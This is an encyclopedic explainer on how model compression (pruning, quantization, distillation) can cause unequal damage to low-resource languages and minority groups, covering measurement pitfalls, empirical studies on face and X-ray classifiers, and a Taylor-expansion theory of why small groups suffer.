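# Unequal damage from model compression: low-resource languages and minority groups

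## What do pruning, quantization and distillation do to a model?

Model compression makes a trained machine-learning model smaller or cheaper to run. Its three main methods are pruning, which removes parts of the model; quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits; and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Each method can reduce quality, and developers usually measure the loss with a single metric, such as an average over a whole test set or a score on an English test. Since about 2019, researchers have asked whether such a metric hides larger losses for some of the people a model serves, such as speakers of languages with little written text or members of minority groups.

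Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by fixed numbers called weights, and passes the sums to the next layer. Training sets the weights. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and they differ with every input. Large language models have billions of weights, and developers usually store each one in 16 bits, or two bytes. This version is called the full-precision model, and most comparisons use it as the baseline.

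*Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 7 billion weights needs about 13 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, 7 GB at 8 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits. A smaller model also runs faster, because the processor has to read the weights from memory each time it generates a token (a word or piece of a word). *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) cut a language model with 175 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 3. The model then ran on one graphics processor instead of five, and about 3.25 times faster.

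### Pruning

*The Low-Resource Double Bind* (Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker, 2021) describes pruning in three stages. Developers train a full network, gradually remove weights that seem unimportant, and then train the remaining network further to recover some of the lost performance. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a network at 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten.

Pruning methods differ mainly in how they measure importance. Magnitude pruning, the simplest method and a very common choice, removes the weights closest to zero. Of the weights 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04, it would remove 0.04 first. A weight's absolute size is only a proxy for its importance, because it doesn't show which inputs depend on that weight.

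Unstructured pruning removes individual weights scattered through the network. It can remove a large share of a model's weights, but the model runs faster only with software or hardware that can skip the missing ones. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels or layers, leaving a smaller network that runs faster on ordinary chips. Retraining a very large model after pruning takes a lot of computation, so developers often prune such models in one step, with little or no training afterwards.

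### Quantization

Quantization keeps every weight but rounds it to a coarser grid. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, and Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, give the same formula for the simplest version. With N bits per weight:

scale = (largest absolute weight) / (2^(N−1) − 1)

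stored integer = weight / scale, rounded to the nearest whole number

When the model runs, the software multiplies each stored integer by the scale to recover an approximate weight. At 4 bits the divisor is 2³ − 1 = 7, so the integers run from −7 to 7. For the weights 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04 the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1.

| Original weight | Weight / scale | Stored integer | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
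| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 0.26 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The largest weight stays the same and the smallest is rounded to zero, as if it had been pruned. This happens because the 0.70 sets the step size for all three weights. Without it, the step would be 0.26 / 7, or about 0.037, and the weight 0.04 would be rounded to 0.037. Using more bits also helps. At 8 bits the divisor is 127, so the step is about 0.0055 and the three weights become 0.70, 0.259 and 0.039.

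One large weight coarsens the grid for every weight that shares its scale, so the usual remedy is to have fewer weights share each scale. Instead of a single scale for a whole matrix, the software can keep one for each column or for each group of weights, typically 128. An outlier then coarsens the grid only within its own group. The extra scales take up storage, which Frantar and colleagues put at about 0.15 bits per weight for groups of 128.

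All of this concerns weight-only quantization, which rounds the weights in advance and leaves the activations at 16 bits. It saves memory, and it saves time when reading from memory is the bottleneck. Weight-and-activation quantization also rounds the activations, so the chip can multiply in low precision. Marchisio and colleagues report that this can up to double throughput. It is harder to do well because activations change with every input, so the best results require computing new scales at run time. In large models, a few activations are also far bigger than the rest, which causes the same problem as the 0.70 above.

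Developers can also choose when to round. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training, so the weights adapt to it. Post-training quantization rounds a finished model and takes far less compute, so it is the usual choice for large language models.

Plain rounding works well at 8 bits but not much below. The usual measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a language model predicts text. It is *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing evenly among eight tokens. In Frantar and colleagues' tests on English Wikipedia text, the 175-billion-weight model OPT-175B had a perplexity of 8.34 at full precision. Plain rounding raised it to 10.54 at 4 bits and to about 7,300 at 3 bits, where the model was useless. Their own method reached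 8.37 at 4 bits and 8.68 at 3 bits.

That method is one of five names that recur in work on compressed language models:

- GPTQ, Frantar and colleagues' method, rounds a layer's weights column by column and, after each column, shifts the weights not yet rounded so that they offset the error just made. Its aim is to keep the layer's outputs on some sample text close to the original outputs.
- AWQ scales up the most influential weights before rounding and scales their inputs down to match. In the example above, doubling 0.04 to 0.08 makes it round to 0.1, and halving the input turns that into an effective 0.05 instead of 0.
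- NF4, which *QLoRA* (2023) introduced, swaps the evenly spaced grid for 16 levels that suit a bell curve, packed closely near zero, where most weights lie.
- GGUF is a file format. It holds a whole model in a single file, usually with quantized weights, and Hugging Face's *GGUF* documentation presents it as a way to run large models on local devices.
- FP8 is a family of 8-bit floating-point numbers. In the version that *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends for weights and activations, four bits hold an exponent and three hold the digits, so the steps are fine near zero and coarse for large values.

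GPTQ and AWQ need calibration data, a small text sample that the developer runs through the model to decide how to round its weights, whereas NF4 uses only the weights (Basta, 2026, *Towards Green AI*). In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) rounded a 6.7-billion-weight model to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the weight channels (each channel is the weights that act on one input feature) at 16 bits. Perplexity fell only to 22.37 when they chose the channels with the largest weights, but to 11.39 when they chose those with the largest activations on sample text. The calibration text supplies these activations, so it helps determine which weights count as important.

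The calibration sample is small. Frantar and colleagues used 128 random passages of web text, about 262,000 tokens. Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) point out in *Calibrating Beyond English* that the sample is nearly always English, even for multilingual models. This can skew the rounding in favour of English.

### Distillation

Pruning and quantization alter an existing network, while distillation trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The developer runs training examples through the teacher and records its full set of probabilities. For a photograph of a lynx, these might be 70% lynx, 25% cat and 5% dog, whereas an ordinary label would be just "lynx". The developer then trains the student to match those probabilities, often alongside the true labels. Developers commonly soften the teacher's outputs first, flattening the probabilities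 so that less likely answers carry more weight in training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that training on softened outputs often conveys the boundaries between categories better than training the student from scratch.

Developers also combine the methods, for example by distilling a model and then quantizing the student. A fault in the released model can then come from either step, and developers can identify which one only by testing the model after each step.

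### When is damage unequal?

Here, a group is any subset of the test data that researchers score separately, such as a language, a class of images or a demographic category. A low-resource language is one with little training text, however many people speak it. Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa are low-resource, though each has more than 50 million native speakers by Ahia and colleagues' figures.

Models tend to work worse in such languages before anyone compresses them, so a low score after compression proves nothing by itself. The comparison has to start from each group's own score on the full-precision model. Unequal damage to a group is then

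(group's score before − group's score after) − (overall score before − overall score after)

A positive result means that the group lost more than the model did as a whole. If English falls from 90 to 85 and Hausa from 60 to 55, both lose 5 points. The 30-point gap between them may be unjust, but compression did not cause it. For measures such as perplexity, where lower is better, the signs reverse.

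The overall drop is an average of the groups' drops, weighted by each group's share of the test, so a headline metric can hide damage to a small group. If one group supplies 95% of the test items and loses nothing, while another supplies 5% and loses 10 points, the average falls by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. Most developers would accept that in exchange for a model a quarter of the size. The unequal damage to the small group, its drop minus the overall drop, is 9.5 points. On an English-only test, speakers of other languages have a share of zero, so their losses don't affect the score.

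Marchisio and colleagues report losses as a percentage of each language's full-precision score, which can reverse the ranking by points. A fall from 80 to 72 is larger in points than a fall from 40 to 34, but smaller in proportion (10% against 15%). Marie and Fujita point out that the standard quality scores for translation have no common scale across languages, so an average over languages has little meaning. For translation, it is safer to compare each language's drop with its own baseline and leave out the average.

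Chance level, the score that guessing would earn, also limits how far a score can fall. On a test with four options per question, it is 25%. A group that scores 27% before compression can lose only about 2 points, so a small drop doesn't show that the model is robust for that group.

"Damage" can also refer to three different outcomes. The first is how well a model works for a group, such as whether it translates Igbo correctly or recognizes faces with darker skin. The second is what it writes about a group, such as whether it completes a sentence about Muslims or women with a stereotype. The third is safety, such as whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in Zulu. These need different tests, and a result on one does not carry over to the others. A model could keep its accuracy in a language but stop refusing harmful requests. It could also give fewer harmful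 answers only because it no longer understands the question. Frantar and colleagues, who measured perplexity and performance on a few English tasks, wrote in 2022 that the effect of compression on other measures, particularly bias, deserved thorough study.

### Who runs compressed models?

Most phone users who run a model on their device have no choice but to use a compressed one. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (2026) reports tests of models with 1 to 4 billion weights on an iPhone 14 and a Pixel 8. The 16-bit versions exceeded the phones' memory, so only the 2-, 4- and 6-bit versions ran. By 2026 flagship Android phones could run models of up to about 4 billion weights at 4 bits, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Apple (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight model for its devices with 2-bit quantization. In June 2026 Apple announced successors with 3 billion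 and 20 billion weights, again compressed through quantization-aware training. It also published human ratings, broken down by groups of locales, but these compare the new models with the previous year's and don't measure how compression itself affected quality in any language.

People run quantized models on their own computers through free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio. Many others use compressed models without knowing it, through companies that host open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download). *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists quantization as one way that hosts of the same model differ. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to these hosts, the declared precision ranges from 4 to 16 bits, and some hosts declare none. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) tested 96 of these services and found that 92 answered like the model they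 claimed to offer, but this doesn't show how heavily the hosts had compressed the models.

Checking quality from outside is also difficult. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) measured the speed of the 70-billion-weight model in the open Apertus family at five hosts. It left open how answer quality compared across them, partly because several hosts do not expose the probabilities that most of its benchmarks need.

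Heavy compression is most useful where computing power is scarce, and those are often the places whose languages have little training text. Ahia and colleagues call this the low-resource double bind. As evidence, they matched each of 22 languages to the country with the most speakers, then compared the amount of text available in the language with the local price of a gigabyte of mobile data as a share of monthly income. Data tended to cost more relative to income where the language had less text. The price of data is a rough proxy for access to computing power, and one country per language is a crude match, but limited hardware also calls for heavier compression. For budget phones with 2 to 4 GB of memory, Maliakkal and colleagues recommend 4-bit weights and pruning 50–70% of the model. For machines with more than 8 GB, they recommend 8 or 16 bits and at most 20% pruning. A Hausa speaker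 with a cheap phone would therefore tend to get the most heavily compressed version of a model that was trained on little Hausa text.

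## Which images and people do pruned classifiers get wrong?

The first evidence that compression can do unequal damage came from image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues found that networks with very different numbers of weights could have nearly the same overall accuracy but disagree about a small set of images. These images tended to be unusual or noisy, and were much harder for both people and networks to classify. Holste, Jiang and colleagues later repeated the method on chest X-rays in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (2023). They wrote that many of the images in the 2019 study showed several prominent objects or had fine-grained, unreliable labels.

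### How researchers find the affected images

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights will disagree about some images even if nobody compresses either of them. A single before-and-after comparison can't separate this noise from the effect of pruning, so the 2019 method compares populations of networks:

1. Train 30 networks without compression, and another 30 at each level of pruning.
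2. For each image, find the label that most of the uncompressed networks choose and the label that most of the pruned networks choose.
3. If the two labels differ, count the image as a Pruning Identified Exemplar (PIE).

If 17 of the 30 uncompressed networks call a photograph "blond" and only 12 of the 30 pruned ones do, the majority label has changed and the photograph is a PIE. If the "blond" votes for another photograph fall from 30 to 16, the majority stays the same and the photograph is not a PIE, even though almost half the pruned networks now give a different answer. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) added a second measure that catches such cases. It sums the size of the change in votes over all the labels, which gives 5 + 5 = 10 for the first photograph and 14 + 14 = 28 for the second. The paper also renamed PIEs "Compression Identified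 Exemplars", because the method works for quantization too.

Neither measure requires the correct label, or the sex or age of anyone in the picture, so an auditor can use them to pick out images worth checking by hand. But a PIE is a flip, an item whose outcome changes after compression, and the change can be for better or worse. With only two labels, either the unpruned networks' majority or the pruned networks' majority must be right, so some PIEs are images that the pruned networks corrected. *Measure Twice, Cut Once*, a 2021 paper on measuring bias in compressed networks, also warns that not every flagged image is a problem.

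In the 2020 experiments, networks with up to 90% of their weights removed correctly classified about half of the flagged images, compared with at least 94% of all images. Much of that gap probably follows from how flagged images are defined. An image is most likely to be flagged when the networks are almost evenly split on its label, and an even split between two labels means that half the networks are wrong.

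### Hair colour, sex and age in CelebA

Hooker and colleagues ran those experiments on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that people labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small standard classifier, to predict whether a person has blond hair.

| Compression | Accuracy | Images whose majority label changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.73% | – |
| 30% pruned | 94.75% | 555 |
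| 50% pruned | 94.81% | 638 |
| 70% pruned | 94.44% | 990 |
| 90% pruned | 94.07% | 3,229 |
| 95% pruned | 93.39% | 5,057 |
| 99% pruned | 90.98% | 8,754 |
| 8-bit quantization (two methods) | 94.65% | 404 and 414 |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by less than 0.7 points, but it changed the majority label on almost six times as many images as removing 30% did. Quantization changed fewer labels than even the lightest pruning.

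That reassuring result covers only 8-bit quantization. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) reports how much quantized vision-language models, which process images and text together, relied on spurious correlations. These are cues, such as a typical background, that often accompany the right answer but aren't part of it. Standard quantization methods increased this reliance by 2.7% with 8-bit weights and by 12.5% with 4-bit weights. The most robust method made no significant difference at 8 or 6 bits but increased reliance by 3.7% at 4 bits.

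To see whom pruning affected, Hooker and colleagues split the errors by CelebA's labels for sex and age. A false positive here is a person with other hair whom the network calls blond, and a false negative is a blond person whom it misses. The paper gives the changes at 95% pruning as relative increases. Applied to the rates before pruning, they work out as follows:

| Group | False positives | False negatives | All errors |
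|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.7% → 67.9% | 2.4% → 3.0% |
| Women | 4.12% → 4.38% | 19.1% → 26.8% | 7.2% → 8.9% |
| Young | 2.59% → 2.68% | 21.4% → 28.6% | 5.2% → 6.2% |
| Older | 3.18% → 4.33% | 24.5% → 33.1% | 5.7% → 7.8% |

Hooker and colleagues report that false positives rose by 49.5% for men but only 6.3% for women. They link this to the scarcity of blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women.

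The table supports that reading only weakly. The two increases are only 0.46 and 0.26 points. False positives among men are, by definition, men who aren't blond, so these errors don't affect the rare group. The errors that affect blond men are false negatives, which rose less for them than for blond women, both in points and in proportion. The full-precision networks already missed 63% of blond men, a serious failure that pruning didn't cause.

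The result for age is firmer. Both error rates rose more for older people than for young people, by either measure, and the false positive rate for older men went from 1.1% to 2.3%. The same comparison isn't possible for women, because the published figures for young and older women repeat those for all young and all older people, probably by mistake.

### How much pruning does it take?

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, also tested pruned ResNet-18 networks on CelebA and found much less harm than the 2020 study. That study removed the same share of weights from every layer, whereas they ranked weights across the whole network and removed the smallest. They also trained for longer, and most of their networks predicted all 40 attributes at once. Accuracy was 90.4% before pruning and 91.5% with 99% of the weights removed. Part of the damage seen in 2020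 may therefore have come from a cruder pruning method.

Their main measure is bias amplification, which shows whether a network exaggerates a link between an attribute and a group. For an attribute that goes with being female, it is

(women's share of the people the network gives the attribute) − (women's share of the people who really have it)

If women are 60% of the people with wavy hair in the test set and 65% of the people the network labels as wavy-haired, the bias amplification is 0.05. Iofinova and colleagues calculated bias amplification for four CelebA categories: male, young, chubby and pale-skinned. It barely changed at sparsities up to 90%, rose slightly between 90% and 95%, and rose clearly above 95%. MobileNet, a smaller network that is harder to prune, showed the same pattern at slightly lower sparsities.

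This doesn't directly contradict the 2020 findings, because bias amplification doesn't measure error rates. If pruning made a network miss a tenth of the blond men and a tenth of the blond women it used to identify, it would be less accurate for both groups, but the ratio of men to women among the people it labeled blond would stay the same.

Two properties of the unpruned network, both of which a developer can check before pruning, predicted where the bias would grow. The first was the bias amplification of each attribute, which accounted for about 73% of the variation at the highest sparsities. The second was uncertainty, which Iofinova and colleagues defined as a predicted probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Uncertain images were heavily over-represented among those whose majority label changed. When the researchers substituted the correct labels for the 5% of predictions about which the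 unpruned network was least certain, the average bias amplification of a 99.5% sparse network fell by 23%.

Pruned networks also predicted the less common value of an attribute less often. Before pruning, they predicted it about 90% as often as it occurred, and at 99.5% sparsity this fell to 81%. Iofinova and colleagues corrected this by adjusting the cut-off probability for each attribute until the network predicted each value as often as it occurred. The correction did not use anyone's sex or age, but it almost eliminated bias amplification at sparsities up to 90%.

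Networks trained to predict a single attribute hardly changed at any sparsity, but they were already about as biased as the most heavily pruned 40-attribute networks. For the attribute "oval face", bias amplification by sex was 0.15 in the unpruned single-attribute network and 0.04 in the unpruned 40-attribute network. Iofinova and colleagues suggest that learning many attributes together gives a network richer features, and that extreme pruning removes this advantage.

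Other results show that removing up to 90% of the weights is not always safe. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) used the same blond-hair task to test a pruning method designed to make networks ignore spurious cues. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the weights were gone, but accuracy for the worst-served group varied much more and was highest with 40–50% removed. In *Balancing Act*, Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict race from UTKFace, another set of face photographs, and removed 90% of the weights. On the training images, accuracy for the group labelled "Others" fell about 10 points more than overall accuracy. On new images, none of the remedies they tried, including their own, removed the disparities.

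Pruning can also narrow gaps between groups if the developer chooses which weights to remove with that aim. *FairPrune* (2022) presents such a method for networks that diagnose skin disease. On one dataset, it made results for men and women more equal while preserving accuracy. It worked best at fairly low pruning ratios, because accuracy could suffer at higher ones.

Whether the damage looks unequal also depends on how people are grouped. In *Prune Responsibly*, Paganini (2020) removed about 98.6% of the weights from a network that reads handwritten digits, and average accuracy fell from about 97% to 78%. The test set records who wrote each digit. Accuracy fell at similar rates for the three groups of writers, which included high-school students and government employees, but accuracy on one writer's digits fell from 100% to 47.7%. This was an extreme case from a single training run, but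 accuracy tended to fall more for writers whose digits slanted more or whose strokes were unusually thick or thin.

More recent work covers larger models and other kinds of compression. In *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, Zawish and Davy (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP divides each image into patches, and they had it process only half of them while keeping all its weights. Across eight datasets, five of six standard methods for choosing the patches changed accuracy for the worst-served group by about 7% or less on average. The sixth kept the patches that best matched a text description and cut that accuracy by 37%. In photographs of waterbirds, for example, the water matched the text better than the bird did. Average accuracy also fell under this method, from 80% to 59%, so someone checking only the average would have noticed the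 problem.

### Rare, difficult or mislabelled?

An image can be vulnerable to pruning because the training data had few images like it, because it is hard to classify, or because its label is wrong. These causes overlap. For instance, a rare disease is also harder to diagnose, and a hard case is more likely to be mislabeled.

Paganini tried to separate the effects of rarity and difficulty, using 120,906 networks trained on eight sets of small images, such as digits, clothing and animals. She fitted a regression that predicted each class's accuracy after pruning and controlled for its accuracy beforehand, the sparsity, the pruning method and the type of network. Classes that were rarer or more complex had lower accuracy after pruning than otherwise similar ones. Her measure of complexity was crude because it reflects how varied the pixel values in an image are, which is only loosely related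 to how hard the image is to recognize.

The chest X-rays give the most detailed evidence on rarity. Holste and colleagues used two collections of about 112,000 and 257,000 images, each labeled for about 20 findings. The most common finding appeared more than 70,000 times in training and the rarest fewer than 100. They trained 30 networks on each collection and pruned them in steps, removing up to 95% of the weights. Average performance didn't fall significantly until 60–65% of the weights had been removed. Performance on rare diseases began to fall at lower sparsities than performance on common ones. The correlation between a disease's frequency and the sparsity at which its score had dropped by a fifth was 0.61 in one collection and 0.93 in the other. In the first collection, the five rarest findings were 3 to 15 times as common among PIEs as among other images.

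Their scoring may exaggerate the pattern somewhat. They used average precision, which is higher when a network ranks X-rays that show a disease above those that don't. Ranking the X-rays at random would score roughly the share of X-rays with the disease. That share may be a sizeable fraction of the full score for a common disease but is close to zero for a very rare one, so a rare disease can lose a larger proportion of its score before it reaches chance.

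Pruning can damage some classes more than others even when none of them is rare. Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, used datasets in which every class has the same number of images. For each class, they measured the gap between its accuracy and the overall accuracy, as a fraction of the overall accuracy. Mild pruning narrowed these gaps, but heavy pruning, usually 95% or more, widened them, so classes that were already weak fell further behind.

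Dividing by overall accuracy affects whether a gap counts as wider. In an example from Good and colleagues, one class falls from 90% to 70% and another from 70% to 50%. Both lose 20 points, so the damage is equal in points, but the gap relative to overall accuracy grows by a third. This division can't fully explain their results, because removing weights at random also lowered accuracy but narrowed the relative gaps.

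Neither group size nor difficulty fully explains which faces pruned classifiers get wrong. *FairGRAPE* (2022) reports results for networks that predict gender from UTKFace, a dataset in which White faces are the largest group. After pruning with SNIP, a method that uses gradients to choose which weights to remove, accuracy fell by 4.4 points for Asian faces, 3.8 for White, 1.6 for Indian and 1.1 for Black. Asian faces had the lowest accuracy before pruning, which suggests that difficulty matters. But White faces lost more accuracy than Black or Indian faces, even though they were the most numerous and among the easiest to classify. When only non-White faces were used to choose the weights, the loss grew to 5.9 points for Asian faces and 2.5 for Black faces.

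Wrong labels are the least tested explanation. Holste and colleagues showed six radiologists 240 X-rays, half of them PIEs. The radiologists fully agreed with the given label for 55% of the PIEs and 57.5% of the others. They also rated the PIEs as slightly lower in quality and harder to diagnose. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract presents them as findings.

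Still, there is reason to expect mislabelled images among the PIEs. A network can learn a common kind of image from general features, but it may have to memorize a rare one, and it can fit a wrong label only by memorizing it. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) therefore predicted that limiting memorization, for example by making a model smaller, would hurt under-represented groups most. Dam, Joseph and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effect of the Long Tail on Neural Network Compression* (2023) that disagreements between full and compressed networks were correlated with memorized training images.

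Forgetting a mislabelled image is an improvement. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022) describes experiments that gave some training images random labels. Moderately pruned networks fitted those labels less closely than unpruned networks did and performed better on new images, and the benefit grew with the share of wrong labels. A count of PIEs can therefore include mislabelled images that the network benefits from forgetting, as well as real losses.

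A network's confidence alone doesn't separate unusual images from mislabelled ones. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which 20% of the images were unusual and another 20% had random labels. By the end of ordinary training, the networks gave both kinds the same low probabilities. The researchers then trained new networks and, in each round, varied the images the network was least confident about by randomly flipping and cropping them. Confidence rose for the unusual images and stayed low for the mislabelled ones. The distinction matters because unusual images call for more data like them, while mislabelled ones need corrected labels. The study tested only unpruned networks, so we don't yet know how many PIEs are of each kind.

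## Why can pruning hurt a small group while the average holds?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. For a classifier, the loss on one image is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. Once training has brought the average loss to a minimum, small changes to the weights barely affect it, but they can still raise one group's loss and lower another's. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) based a theory of unequal damage on this fact in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*. Other researchers propose an explanation based on memorization, in which networks store rare cases in capacity that pruning removes.

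### How pruning changes a group's loss

Tran and colleagues compare each group's average loss before and after pruning. To estimate the difference they use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. For a single weight:

change in the group's loss ≈ slope × (change in weight) + ½ × curvature × (change in weight)²

A real network has one slope for each weight, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. Its curvature differs by direction, and a matrix called the Hessian records it. The main theorem puts an upper limit on the damage to a group:

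rise in the group's loss ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖d‖ + ½ × λ × ‖d‖² + smaller terms

Here g is the group's gradient, d is the change in all the weights, and λ is the group's largest curvature in any direction. Bars around a list of numbers mean the square root of the sum of their squares. Pruning changes the weights by the same d for every group, so groups can differ in this formula only through g and λ.

The gradient term reaches its upper limit only when pruning moves the weights straight along the group's gradient. In a network with millions of weights, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so the term is close to zero if the pruning direction is unrelated to the gradient. A group with a large gradient could therefore lose a lot, but it won't necessarily.

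### Why the average doesn't move

At a minimum of the average loss, the average slope is zero in every direction. The average slope is the sum of the groups' slopes, each multiplied by the group's share of the training data, so the groups' slopes have to cancel. With one group of 90% and another of 10%:

0.9 × (large group's slope) + 0.1 × (small group's slope) = 0

If the small group makes up 10% of the data and the average loss has zero slope, the small group's slope is nine times as steep as the large group's and has the opposite sign. For example, if the slopes along some direction are 0.9 and −0.1, moving the weights by 0.1 in that direction raises the small group's loss by 0.09 and lowers the large group's by 0.01. The average changes by 0.1 × 0.09 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.

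Moving the weights by 0.1 in the opposite direction lowers the small group's loss by 0.09. The gradient term can therefore help the small group as easily as harm it. It makes small groups' loss vary more under compression, but it is no reason to expect that loss to rise on average.

Curvature supplies that reason. Because the formula squares the change in weight, positive curvature raises the loss whichever way the weights move. Suppose the small group's curvature is 20 and the large group's is 2:

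| Change in weight | Small group's loss (10% of data) | Large group's loss (90% of data) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, gradient term only | +0.09 | −0.01 | 0 |
| −0.1, gradient term only | −0.09 | +0.01 | 0 |
| +0.1, both terms | +0.19 | 0 | +0.019 |
| −0.1, both terms | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.019 |

Average loss rises by 0.019 in both directions, but the small group's loss rises by 0.19 in one and 0.01 in the other. A developer who watched only the average couldn't tell these outcomes apart. Averaged over the two directions, loss rises by 0.10 for the small group and 0.01 for the large group, and all of that increase comes from curvature.

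Some pruning methods also miss this damage because they rely on the average loss. Good and colleagues describe gradient pruning, which multiplies each weight's value by the slope of the average loss and removes the weights whose scores are closest to zero. If two groups make up 10% and 90% of the data, a weight with respective group slopes of 0.9 and −0.1 would score zero, so it would be among the first weights this method removes.

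The nine-to-one ratio depends on having exactly two groups, the only case for which Tran and colleagues prove their result. With three or more groups, the average can stay flat without the smallest group having the largest gradient, because the larger groups can cancel each other. For example, if groups of 50%, 40% and 10% have slopes of −0.4, 0.5 and 0, the average slope is zero and so is the smallest group's. *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning* (2023) extends the proof to more groups by assuming that group gradients lie within 90 degrees of each other. At an exact minimum, this assumption can hold only among the larger groups, because gradients that all pointed roughly the same way couldn't cancel.

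### Which groups have high curvature?

Tran and colleagues link curvature to the decision boundary, the dividing line at which a classifier switches from one label to another. For a classifier with two labels, they show that a group's largest curvature is at most the average, over its images, of

p(1 − p) × (sensitivity)² + error × (curvature of the output)

Here p is the probability the network gives one of the labels, and sensitivity measures how strongly p responds to changes in the weights. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network is evenly split, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Groups with many uncertain or wrong predictions can therefore have high curvature. Consistent with this, Iofinova and colleagues found that pruning mostly changed the labels of images the unpruned network was already unsure about.

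The formula doesn't include group size, so a small group that the network classifies easily should be fairly safe, while a large, difficult one could suffer. Small groups are at risk because networks tend to be less accurate and less certain about them. The formula also helps explain why Good and colleagues found that heavy pruning widened the relative gaps between classes of equal size. Such classes have equally steep slopes, so the difference between them must come from something other than the size effect.

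### What did the experiments test?

Tran and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to predict ethnicity from the UTKFace photographs, then pruned its smallest weights at several rates. They averaged the results over ten runs. White faces made up about 42% of the images, and faces labelled "Others" about 7%. Accuracy for White faces hardly changed and rose under heavy pruning, while accuracy for "Others" fell sharply. Smaller groups had larger gradients, and groups closer to the decision boundary had higher curvature. VGG-19, an older and larger network, gave similar results for ethnicity and gender.

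Small size, low accuracy, large gradients and high curvature tended to occur together across five groups, so these comparisons can't show which factor caused the damage. In nearly all the experiments, the groups were also the labels the network had to predict, so a small group was also a rare label. Pruning might affect a minority differently if its members are spread across every label, such as older people when the network predicts hair colour.

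One experiment did change a cause directly, a group's share of the training data. UTKFace has roughly as many men as women, and the men started with the larger gradient. The researchers repeated the men's images up to 20 times in the training data for a ResNet-50, and with enough copies the men's gradient fell below the women's. The same happened for three of nine age groups. This is good evidence that a group's share of the training data affects its gradient, but the experiment didn't test whether the extra copies protected the group when the network was pruned.

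Some of the paper's results show the opposite effect. In a small five-layer network, heavier pruning narrowed the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served age groups, from 17.9 points at 30% pruning to 13.4 points at 90%.

*Disparate Impact on Group Accuracy of Linearization for Private Inference* (2024) applies the same kind of bound to linearization, which simplifies a network by replacing some of its ReLU functions (the steps between layers that turn negative numbers into zero) with linear ones. On UTKFace, smaller groups again had larger gradients, and the gradients shrank as the network kept more of its ReLUs. The mathematics therefore isn't specific to pruning and covers any small change to the weights, including rounding.

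The pruning recipe can matter more than any of this. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studied small models that detect intrusions into networks of connected devices. Removing weights layer by layer caused most of the damage to particular classes. Changing the recipe avoided that damage, though a smaller amount from other causes remained. The researchers note that earlier image studies mostly used large networks, pruned them gradually and left the first layer intact, so the new finding doesn't overturn those results.

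### Where do the assumptions fail?

The approximation is reliable only when the change in weights is small. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve around zero, removing the smallest half of them changes the layer by about 27% (the length of d divided by the length of the original list of weights), and removing 90% changes it by about 75%. Plain rounding with one scale per 128 weights changes it by about 0.6% at 8 bits, 12% at 4 bits, 27% at 3 bits and 77% at 2 bits. The theory should work well at 8 bits but is much less reliable at 2 bits or 90% sparsity, where the "smaller terms" may be the largest. OPT-175B collapses under plain 3-bit rounding, which shows that a large language model can depart far from a smooth approximation.

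Retraining after pruning complicates the calculation further because it also changes the surviving weights. The theory can describe the total change, but the direction of that change depends on the retraining data as well as on which weights the developer removed.

The groups' slopes cancel only if training ends at a minimum. Developers usually stop training a large language model while its loss is still falling, so the average slope isn't zero. They then train it to follow instructions on different data with a different mix of languages, after which the slopes for the original languages need not cancel. Even at an exact minimum, the slopes cancel only when each group is weighted by its share of the training data, so pruning can still change the average on a test set with different shares.

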